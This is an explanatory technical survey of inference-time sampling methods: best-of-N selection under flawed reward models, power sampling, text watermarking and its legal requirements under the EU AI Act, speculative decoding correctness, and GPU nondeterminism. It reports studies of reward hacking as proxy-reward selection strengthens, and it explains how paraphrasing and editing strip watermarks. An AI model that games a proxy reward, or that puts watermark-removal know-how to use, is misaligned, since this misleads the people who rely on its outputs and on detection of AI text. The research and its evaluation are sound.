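| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. At 8,192 replies, best-of-N did worse than not selecting at all.

The last column shows the remedy Huang and colleagues propose. Under p*, a reply's weight grows exponentially with its reward, so one badly overrated reply can dominate. Their method gives a reply zero weight if its reward is below a threshold, and above the threshold the weight grows only linearly. The number of replies it needs grows roughly as R/b, which is about 10 instead of 22,000 in the rejection sampling example. They prove that the method's quality doesn't collapse as N grows.

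The test somewhat favours their method, because they report it at its best setting of b, while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 replies. A fairer comparison would use best-of-N at its best N. On the other tasks, many of the differences are within the margins of error. On GSM8K, replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest helped best-of-N far more than changing the selection rule did.

A flawed reward limits how well any selection rule can do. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that depends on the reward model's error and on how rarely the base model produces good replies. If good replies make up 1% of the base model's output and the reward is typically wrong by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then every selection rule will, in some case, fall short of the good replies by at least 0.25.

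Khalaf and colleagues studied the same problem with two designs. In the first, they generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made the proxy reward equal to the true one except among the top-scoring replies, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned b gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N when choosing among about 50 or more replies. This shows how the failure works, but the design guarantees that it occurs.

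The second design is closer to practice. A large reward model, AlpacaRM, provided the true reward, and small models learned to imitate it from its preferences between pairs of replies. In some runs the experimenters reversed a quarter of the preferences to simulate disagreement between people. Each small model then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as N increased. In others the small model was so poor that any selection lowered the true reward below the base model's.

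Their remedy is to tune N or b on a sample of replies that have both proxy and true scores. An operator could get the true scores from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every request. One pool of scored replies is enough to estimate the average true reward at every N.

The method relies on a theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call the inevitability of reward hacking. According to the theorem, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Decline isn't inevitable, because one of these possibilities is steady improvement. The theorem is also too broad, because it doesn't hold for every bounded true reward, as claimed. Suppose that quality is 1 for replies between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy reward and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05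 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it turns twice. An operator should therefore plot the whole curve within the budget rather than stop at the first peak.

A safety filter adds a second source of error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) explains that the filter's mistakes determine which unsafe replies remain in the pool, and the reward model's mistakes determine which reply is selected.

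### Power sampling

Some methods use the base model's own probability as the reward and need no reward model at all. If r(y) = b(α − 1) · log p(y), the target becomes

p*(y) ∝ p(y)ᵅ

This is the power distribution. With α above 1, it makes likely replies more likely. Lowering the temperature to 1/α applies the same exponent to each next token separately, and Karan and Du stress that the results differ. The toy example, which has no reward now, shows why. With α = 4:

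| Reply | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN, then "4" | 0.380 | 0.165 | 0.548 |
| PLAN, then "5" | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GUESS, then "4" | 0.330 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| GUESS, then "5" | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.140 |
| All right answers | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.860 |

Sampling at a low temperature favours GUESS at the first step because it uses only the probabilities for that step, 0.6 for GUESS and 0.4 for PLAN. The power distribution uses the probabilities of complete replies, and the most likely reply begins with PLAN. GUESS has the higher total only because two fairly likely replies begin with it.

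Karan and Du sample approximately from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it at temperature 0.25. It then calculates the ratio of the new version's p(y)ᵅ to the old version's, corrected for how likely the program was to propose each version. If the ratio is at least 1, it accepts the new version. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio. It makes ten attempts, extends the text by 192 tokens and repeats. On MATH500 this required about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

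They compared the method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which they trained on mathematics problems only. HumanEval tests programming.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| with power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| after GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
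| with temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| with power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| after GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics, which GRPO had trained the models for, and did better on code. Its outputs were also more varied, and it beat GRPO when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that the Qwen model gained on MATH500. For Phi, GRPO was a weak baseline because it barely improved mathematics and made programming worse.

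Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with an estimate of V. At each step, their program takes the eight most likely candidates, writes eight short continuations of each, and averages p(continuation)ᵅ⁻¹. On the Qwen mathematics model, this took 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem instead of 2.5, with about the same accuracy (75.8%). In the same tests, taking the majority answer of 16 ordinary attempts scored 78.9%, higher than both power sampling and GRPO, but voting works only where answers can be compared. On GPQA, power sampling scored 40.9% and voting 38.4%.

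*Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo for the same target and reports a delay close to that of standard decoding.

### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that all three samplers are exact only with unlimited computation and behave quite differently in practice. The probabilities of long texts differ by enormous factors, and raising them to the fourth power gives one candidate nearly all the weight, so each sampler in effect keeps the most likely text it has found. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 copies, the number of copies with meaningful weight fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final copies had only 6 distinct beginnings. Changing α had little effect on the likelihood of the output.

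They then compared Power-SMC with simpler searches for likely text. One samples several replies at temperature 0.25 and picks the one with the highest average log-probability. Every 64 tokens, another keeps the 4 most likely of 16 partial replies and copies them. They also trained models to match the power distribution directly, which avoids the sampler's errors. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500, then GPQA.

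| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with periodic copying | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Trained to match | Failed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

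The simpler searches recover most of the gain on MATH500, as Talwar and colleagues claim, but neither matches Power-SMC on every model and benchmark. Periodic copying scores lower than Power-SMC on GPQA for all three models, and plain selection scores lower on MATH500 for two of them. Many of the gaps are small compared with the standard error, which is about 2 points for an accuracy measured on 500 problems.

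The failed run shows a flaw in the target, the power distribution. Each additional token multiplies a reply's probability by at most 1, which favors short replies, and the exponent strengthens this effect. The Qwen base model therefore learned to end its replies almost immediately. The samplers avoided this only because they never got close to the target.

A model's most likely reply can also be a common mistake or something harmful, and sharpening then makes it more frequent. Ji and colleagues advise using the method only on models that have had safety training or filtering.

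Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, train the model to provide the sampler's benefit itself, so that later requests need only one reply. The model generates 16 candidates for each training question, a frozen copy of the original model assigns each one a weight based on the copy's power distribution, and the model learns from the weighted candidates. To remove the advantage of short replies, the program lowers the weights of finished candidates by the average loss among the unfinished ones. On MATH500, a single reply from the trained model achieved 94% of the gain that the original model got from 16 candidates.

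After training from the same starting point for the same number of steps, the model scored higher than one trained with GRPO, by 3.8 points on MATH500, 4.0 on GSM8K and 5.4 on AIME, even though its training used no correct answers. Part of the difference arises because GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its attempts get the same reward. The comparison covers one implementation and a short, 300-step run, and the standard error of a difference is about 2.9 points, so it doesn't establish that the method is better than reinforcement learning in general. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they found that applying their method after GRPO improved results further.

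The trained models became sharper than the original, but the measured exponent was between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on the training settings, rather than the target of 4. As with the samplers, accuracy improved even though the models did not reach the power distribution.

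## Marking text so that it can be detected later

Unlike the methods described so far, a watermark is meant to make a reply recognisable later without changing its quality. Its pattern is in the words, so it survives copying and pasting, which usually removes a label stored in a file's metadata.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides watermarking schemes into three parts. A seed generator combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number, the seed, that looks random to anyone without the key. The sampler uses the seed to pick the next token. A scoring function later recomputes the seeds from the finished text and measures how well the tokens agree with them. Checking a document takes little compute because it requires the key and the text but not the model.

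### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the seed to colour the vocabulary. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It hashes the previous token to get a seed.
2. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and draws a token as usual.

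In the example with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose that B and D are green and δ is 2. B's probability rises from 0.234 to 0.641, and A's falls from 0.636 to 0.236. The combined probability of the two green tokens rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The lists change with the preceding token, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

The detector repeats the colouring and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a text written without the key should be green at about that rate. For G green tokens out of T, the test statistic is

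z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

The score z is the excess of green tokens over the expected number, measured in standard deviations. With γ at one half and 200 tokens, the expected number is 100. If the text contains 140, then z = 40/√50, or about 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score that high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which gives about 3 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. They generated about 500 news passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and set δ to 2. The passages had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of them.

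The false-alarm rate is correct only if the tokens' colours are independent, and repetition violates this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" 20 times produces 20 green tokens. The detector should therefore count each repeated pair only once.

### Why facts, code and short texts carry little signal

A green bias can only matter where more than one token is plausible. If a red token has a probability of 99%, it is still by far the most likely after a δ of 2 is added to the green tokens. The table shows how much text the test then needs, with γ at one half.

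| Typical step | Expected green share | Tokens until z averages 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of equally likely tokens | 88% | About 28 |
| News passages in the OPT test | 80% | About 45 |
| One token at 99%, many unlikely ones | 52% | About 13,000 |

Code and factual answers contain many steps at which the next token is highly predictable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a loop that begins `for (i=0;`, which a programmer and a model would continue in the same way, so no detector could tell their versions apart. Most of the passages that their test missed were also predictable, typically because the model was reproducing text from its training data. Banning red tokens outright would strengthen the mark, but the model could then fail to write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" were red.

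Short texts have a separate problem, because chance has more influence on a small count. A passage of 50 tokens needs 40 green ones to pass the threshold, so text that is 80% green on average would pass only about half the time. Lowering the threshold to z = 2 would catch nearly all such passages but also flag about 2% of unmarked texts, which is too many if marked texts are rare. If 1 text in 100 is marked, a detector that catches every marked text and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones still produces about one false accusation for every correct one.

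### Aaronson's keyed draw

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's method for OpenAI leaves the logits alone. In a November 2022 passage that *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes, Aaronson proposed choosing the next token "pseudorandomly", using a function whose key only the model's operator knows. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, state the rule formally. The seed gives every token v a number U(v) between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the highest

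log U(v) / p(v)

Suppose the five tokens get the numbers 0.40, 0.90, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.50. A then scores −1.44, B scores −0.45 and the others score below −7, so the program picks B.

With the sign reversed, each score behaves like a random waiting time that averages 1/p(v), and the program picks the token with the shortest time. Token v has the shortest time with a probability of exactly p(v), so the method preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys. It is usually called the Gumbel method, after an equivalent way of drawing tokens.

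Chosen tokens tend to have a high U, so the detector adds up −log(1 − U) over the text. In the example, B contributes 2.3. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages 1.5 if there are two equally likely tokens at each step, about 7.5 if there are a thousand, and 1 if the next token is always certain.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, also acts on the draw. Its seed depends on the key and the last four tokens. From the seed, the program computes several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, a step works like this:

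1. The program draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, possibly with repeats.
2. It pairs them at random, and in each pair the token with the higher score under function 1 wins. A random choice settles ties.
3. The four winners meet in new pairs under function 2, and the last two meet under function 3. The final winner becomes the next token.

The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in the text under all the functions. Unmarked text averages one half, and marked text averages more. Dathathri and colleagues normally use 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates, but a program can calculate the effect of each round directly. One round changes the probabilities to

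p′(v) = p(v) · (1 + g(v) − S)

where g(v) is the token's score and S is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. If B and D score 1, B rises from 0.234 to 0.406 and A falls from 0.636 to 0.467. Over all possible seeds, g(v) and S both average one half, so the factor in brackets averages 1 and the tournament also preserves the model's probabilities.

The green list doesn't have this property. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and one of them is green. With δ at 2, the more likely token has a probability of 98.5% when it is green and 54.9% when it is red. The average is 77%, down from 90%, so the watermark makes unlikely tokens more common.

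SynthID-Text runs after temperature and truncation, so it preserves the distribution those settings produce. Lower temperatures leave it less randomness for choosing tokens, and greedy decoding leaves none. A green list can still mark greedy text, because its bias can change which token ranks first.

### What "distortion-free" means

Developers use this phrase for several different properties, and Dathathri and colleagues separate them. Let pₖ be the distribution that the sampler uses with key k. The weakest property concerns one token:

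average over k of pₖ(v) = p(v), for every token v

For a single sequence, the same equation has to hold for the probability of every complete reply. For K sequences, it has to hold for every combination of K replies that the sampler produces with the same key.

Suppose a prompt asks for a coin flip, and the model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. Aaronson's method uses the same key and the same preceding tokens each time, so it gives every user the same answer. Over many possible keys, "heads" still comes up half the time, which satisfies the equation for one token and for one sequence. But two replies with the same key always agree, when they should agree only half the time, so the method is distorted for two sequences. This matters in practice because an operator normally keeps one key for many replies.

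The same thing can happen within one reply. If the same four tokens recur, the seed recurs too, and the watermark favours the same continuation, which can start a loop. SynthID-Text prevents this by skipping the watermark whenever it has already used the current four-token context. It usually stores contexts only for the current reply, which makes it distortion-free for one sequence but somewhat reduces variety between replies. Storing them for longer would restore the variety, but it takes more computation and leaves more tokens unmarked. The reduced variety is worth measuring in systems that sample several replies and vote among them.

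### The live test on Gemini

Google tested the watermark in its Gemini chatbot by sending a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Google has since used the watermark in Gemini.

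The test is strong evidence against a large loss of quality, but Dathathri and colleagues calculated the rates only from responses that users rated, which were fewer than the full 20 million. Users also judge one reply at a time, so they wouldn't notice if replies became less varied. A smaller controlled test, in which people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions, found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. On the Gemma 7B model, the watermark raised the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

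Dathathri and colleagues also report that SynthID-Text is easier to detect than Aaronson's method in texts of the same length, especially at low temperatures. In a comparison by He and colleagues, Aaronson's method ranks higher at 30 rounds, but their measure assumes a detector that has access to the model's probabilities at every step. A real detector has only the text and the key, so both results can be right.

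### Editing and paraphrase

Editing a token also changes the seeds of the tokens after it, so a token keeps its signal only if it and the tokens that determine its seed all stay unchanged. The next table starts from the average OPT passage, with 80% green tokens, and assumes that someone without the key makes edits at random positions.

| Tokens changed | Signal left, one-token seed | z at 200 tokens | z at 1,000 tokens | Signal left, four-token seed |
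|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.4 | 18.8 | 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 5.4 | 12.0 | 33% |
| 30% | 49% | 4.1 | 9.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3% |

These are calculations, not measured detection rates, and real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more of the signal intact. They show why a watermark survives editing better in longer text and why a longer seed makes it more fragile. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) likewise attributes the robustness of green-list schemes mainly to how they generate the list. A longer seed does have the advantage that its contexts repeat less often.

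Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated a worst case for a version that bans red tokens completely. If an editor who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens to do the most damage, 600 green tokens remain and z is still 6.3.

Paraphrasing is a harder test, because it can replace nearly every word. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens SynthID-Text, but add that it usually changes the text significantly. Any watermark in the wording consists of choices between phrases that mean nearly the same thing, and a rewriter who keeps only the meaning can remove it by making all of those choices again. Still, many people who reuse text change little of it, and a long document can stay detectable after losing most of its signal. The realistic goal is therefore a mark that survives copying and moderate editing.

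Text without a watermark may still have come from a model, since not all models add one. Dathathri and colleagues point out that marking is hard to enforce on open models that people run themselves. A watermark also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because someone who has learned the pattern can imitate it in other text.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a provider uses a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test that prompts a model to make the same choice after many different contexts and looks for shifts that depend on the last few tokens. The choice has to be uncertain, or small fluctuations look like a signal. A model's ordinary preferences can also produce the same pattern as a watermark. Masking repeated contexts, which helps prevent distortion, can switch the watermark off at the position the test examines.

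### Watermark strength and speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves the most time when the large model accepts most of the small model's drafts. Hu and Huang proved in 2024 that a watermarked system can't always keep both the highest possible acceptance rate and the full watermark. They treated the watermark as either fully preserved or lost. He and colleagues replace this with a measure of strength:

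strength = average over k of KL(pₖ‖p)

If a watermark preserves each token's probability on average, its strength can't exceed the entropy of p. It reaches that limit when the key and the context completely determine the token. The minimum number of tokens needed for detection is roughly log(1/a) divided by the average strength, where a is the permitted false-alarm rate. At 3 false alarms per 100,000, detection takes at least 10 tokens for the five-token distribution, which has an entropy of 1.00, and about 190 for a choice between two tokens at 99% and 1%, which has an entropy of 0.056. These figures assume an ideal detector, so practical detectors need more tokens.

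Ordinary speculative decoding weakens the watermark because it uses a truly random number to decide whether to accept each drafted token. The drafted tokens are marked using one set of keyed numbers, and the large model's replacements using another. Even with the key, the detector can't determine which set applies to a given token, so some of its evidence is noise. Google's earlier solution offered two modes, one that kept the speed and one that kept the watermark easy to detect.

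He and colleagues derive the acceptance number from the key as well, so the key determines every decision. They prove that the system reaches both the maximum strength and the maximum acceptance rate while preserving each token's probabilities. This is consistent with Hu and Huang's result because they required each token to follow one particular watermarked distribution, while the new method follows a different one that is just as strong.

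In tests with a 68-million-parameter Llama model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter one, the number of accepted tokens closely matched that of ordinary speculative decoding. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector also caught more texts of a given length than the earlier method. By 200 tokens, it came close to a detector that is always given the right set of numbers. He and colleagues' detector has to infer the right set from the acceptance number, and they had to tune or train it on sample texts. They used low temperatures to make the differences easier to see, so the gain may be smaller at ordinary settings. They leave open how edits affect detection.

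### What EU law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must also make a means of detection available. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

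The law doesn't prescribe watermarks. The solution has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and the guidelines also mention metadata, fingerprints and logs of what a system has generated. They are not binding, but they give the Commission's reading of what text the duty covers:

| Needs marking | Doesn't need marking |
|---|---|
| AI-generated summaries | Source code, including its comments |
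| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Grammar correction and minor polishing |
| Other generated text that people will read | Translations |
| | Single words, captions and labels |
| | Reasoning steps and messages between machines |

Two of these exclusions cover text that is hard to watermark. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (December 2025), the first draft of a code of practice for Article 50, still listed software code and very short texts as unsolved problems.

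The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* appeared on 10 June 2026. According to the code, signing it is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that providers can rely on the code to show that they comply. Providers who don't sign have to demonstrate that their own measures are adequate.

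Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) summarises the code's requirements for text providers. They must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and a single layer of marking is enough because such text can't carry metadata. Their detection tools must in principle be free, and must work with other providers' tools by 2 February 2027. The guidelines exclude single words and captions, which are far shorter than 200 tokens, so a 150-token reply still appears to fall under the Act even though a signatory doesn't have to watermark it.

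About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the section for providers. Signing commits a company to the measures but doesn't show which watermark it uses or how well the detector works.

Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to tell readers that the text is AI-generated. A hidden watermark can't satisfy this requirement, because readers have to see the disclosure when they first encounter the text. The requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

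## Testing whether the sampler is correct and repeatable

The calculations so far assume that a server draws tokens from the distribution its settings describe. But servers take shortcuts to save time, and a faulty shortcut can still produce fluent text. A sampler is correct if it picks each token at the rate its settings imply, and repeatable if the same request always gets the same reply. Neither property implies the other. A sampler that wrongly drops the most likely token can still be repeatable, and a correct sampler can give different replies to the same request if it uses a new random seed each time.

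### How speculative decoding preserves the distribution

Speculative decoding is a shortcut with a proof of correctness. Large models often spend more time fetching their weights from memory than doing arithmetic, so scoring six positions in one pass can take about as long as scoring one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use the spare arithmetic to check guesses from a small draft model. Each round works like this:

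1. The draft model generates a few tokens, say five.
2. The large model computes its probabilities for those five positions and the next one in a single pass.
3. From left to right, the program accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's distribution and q the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to add up to 1.
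5. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the large model's distribution.

To see why this works, take a single position. The draft model proposes x and the program accepts it with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, a. The program rejects the draft with probability 1 − a, which is also the sum of the positive parts of p − q. After a rejection it therefore picks x with probability (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))) / (1 − a). The total probability of x is

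min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 − a) · (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))) / (1 − a) = p(x)

The same argument applies at every later position, given the text before it, so the whole reply follows the large model's distribution. With three tokens, the numbers are:

| Token | Large model, p | Draft model, q | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
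| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

B is the only token the draft model proposes too often. The program accepts B 60% of the time and otherwise replaces it with A. A programmer could easily draw the replacement from p itself by mistake. The output probabilities would then be 0.52, 0.36 and 0.12, and nobody would notice the error by reading the text.

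If the acceptance rate is 0.8 at every position, a round with five drafted tokens yields (1 − 0.8⁶)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.7 tokens on average. In translation tests, Leviathan and colleagues used a 77-million-parameter draft model to speed up an 11-billion-parameter model 2.6 times at temperature 1 and 3.4 times with greedy decoding. The server does more arithmetic in total because it discards its work on rejected draft tokens.

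The proof that speculative decoding preserves the output distribution requires p and q to be the distributions after temperature, masks and truncation. *Meet the Future Halfway* (2026) notes that it holds only "in exact arithmetic". Under greedy decoding, the program keeps drafted tokens until one differs from the large model's top choice. Speculative decoding uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling, so switching it on usually changes the text for a given seed, even when the distribution is unchanged. It can also weaken a watermark.

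### Acceptance rules that give up the guarantee

The exact rule's acceptance rate can't exceed the overlap between the two distributions, which is 0.8 in the example. *DIVERSED* (2026) cites a theorem that any rule with fewer rejections must move the output away from the large model's distribution. *Medusa* (2024) argues, however, that matching the original distribution is usually unnecessary, and according to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), relaxed acceptance is common in practical systems.

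*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) works out which distribution each looser rule really samples from. Applied to the example, its formulas give:

| Rule | What it accepts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | x with probability min(1, p/q) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lenience of 0.5 | As above, but with q halved | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Interpolation | As the exact rule, with the average of p and q as the target | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
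| Typical acceptance (Medusa), cutoff below 0.1 | Any drafted token above an eta-style cutoff on p | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| SpecCascade, m = 0.2 | Any drafted token that passes min-p | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |

Ordinary min-p sampling from the large model would give A a probability of 0.67 and B 0.33. SpecCascade makes B more likely than A because it uses the large model only to determine which tokens are allowed, then samples from those tokens using the draft model's probabilities.

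A fair test therefore compares each rule with the large model under the same truncation. With EAGLE-3, a popular drafting system, typical acceptance scored 69.8% on a mathematics benchmark, versus 76.1% for eta sampling and 73.2% with no truncation. On the same benchmark, SpecCascade scored 76.2%, much closer to its baseline of 76.9%. In another test, its gap grew from 0.4 points on GSM8K to 6.7 on AIME, though 6.7 points is only two of the 30 problems.

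Lenience did better, apparently because it caps how overrepresented a token can become. With a lenience of 0.5, no token can appear at more than twice its proper rate. The model solved 75% to 76% of a set of programming problems when the researchers added only this kind of cap to an interpolation rule, compared with 50% to 66% when they interpolated wherever the draft model overestimated a token.

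Looser rules may not save much time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five of them in 360 combinations of rule, task and pair of models. At the loosest settings, the server accepted 1.34 times as many drafted tokens per round on average, but the replies were 1.54 times as long. The median reply length rose by only 8%, so extreme cases account for much of the average increase in length. Accuracy fell by two points or more in 198 of the 300 combinations with graded answers, and in one coding test it dropped from 58% to 2%. The exception was a cascade rule that can also reject tokens the exact rule would accept, which lost only half a point of accuracy on average. vLLM offered no relaxed rule, so the team patched its sampler to run the tests.

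### Why temperature 0 can give different replies

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but on most servers identical requests still get different replies because of rounding, changing batch sizes and near ties.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A neural network adds long lists of numbers at every layer, and the GPU splits each list into parts.

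How a GPU splits up its calculations can depend on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. The same prompt can get slightly different logits on a busy server than on a quiet one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this is the main reason results vary, and rejects the usual explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results, down to the last bit.

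These differences matter only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. If tokens A and B have logits of 4.000 and 3.999, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on a different context. Low precision makes ties more common. Between 16 and 32, the 16-bit format bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two logits that differ by less than that can round to the same number.

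Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

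The fix was to rewrite three kinds of GPU routine (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they always add each request's numbers in the same order. For attention, this meant fixing the size of the parts the context is split into, instead of the number of parts. A context of 1,000 tokens, for example, always splits into three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

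The fix made generation slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with a better attention routine. That is still 62% longer than standard vLLM took, though Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that SGLang, another open-source server, has since built on the same routines. A different GPU or software version can still change the result.

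Customers of a commercial API usually can't check whether its sampler is correct or repeatable. Anthropic tells developers moving to Claude Opus 5 that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. Since Claude Opus 4.7, its API for Opus models has returned an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, so customers can no longer request greedy decoding.

### A shortcut that dropped the best token

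This kind of variation is harmless in the sense that both candidates were nearly equally good. In August and September 2025, a harmful sampler fault affected Claude users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes it in unusual detail.

Anthropic ran some of its models on Google's TPU chips, spreading each model over many chips. To apply top-p, the server had to sort probabilities held on different chips, which is slow, so it used an approximate top-k operation to find the most likely tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

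In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later found that the model computed probabilities in 16 bits but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that fixed this, and they removed the workaround as no longer necessary.

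The workaround had also hidden a separate fault in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In the example with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, dropping A would raise B's probability from 0.234 to 0.644 and make E, the least probable token, 2.75 times as likely.

The fault sometimes gave users bad replies, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary CPU. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

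Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that grades only the final answer may miss a bad token. The evaluations were also noisy. Two unrelated faults overlapped with this one, one of which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, so user reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

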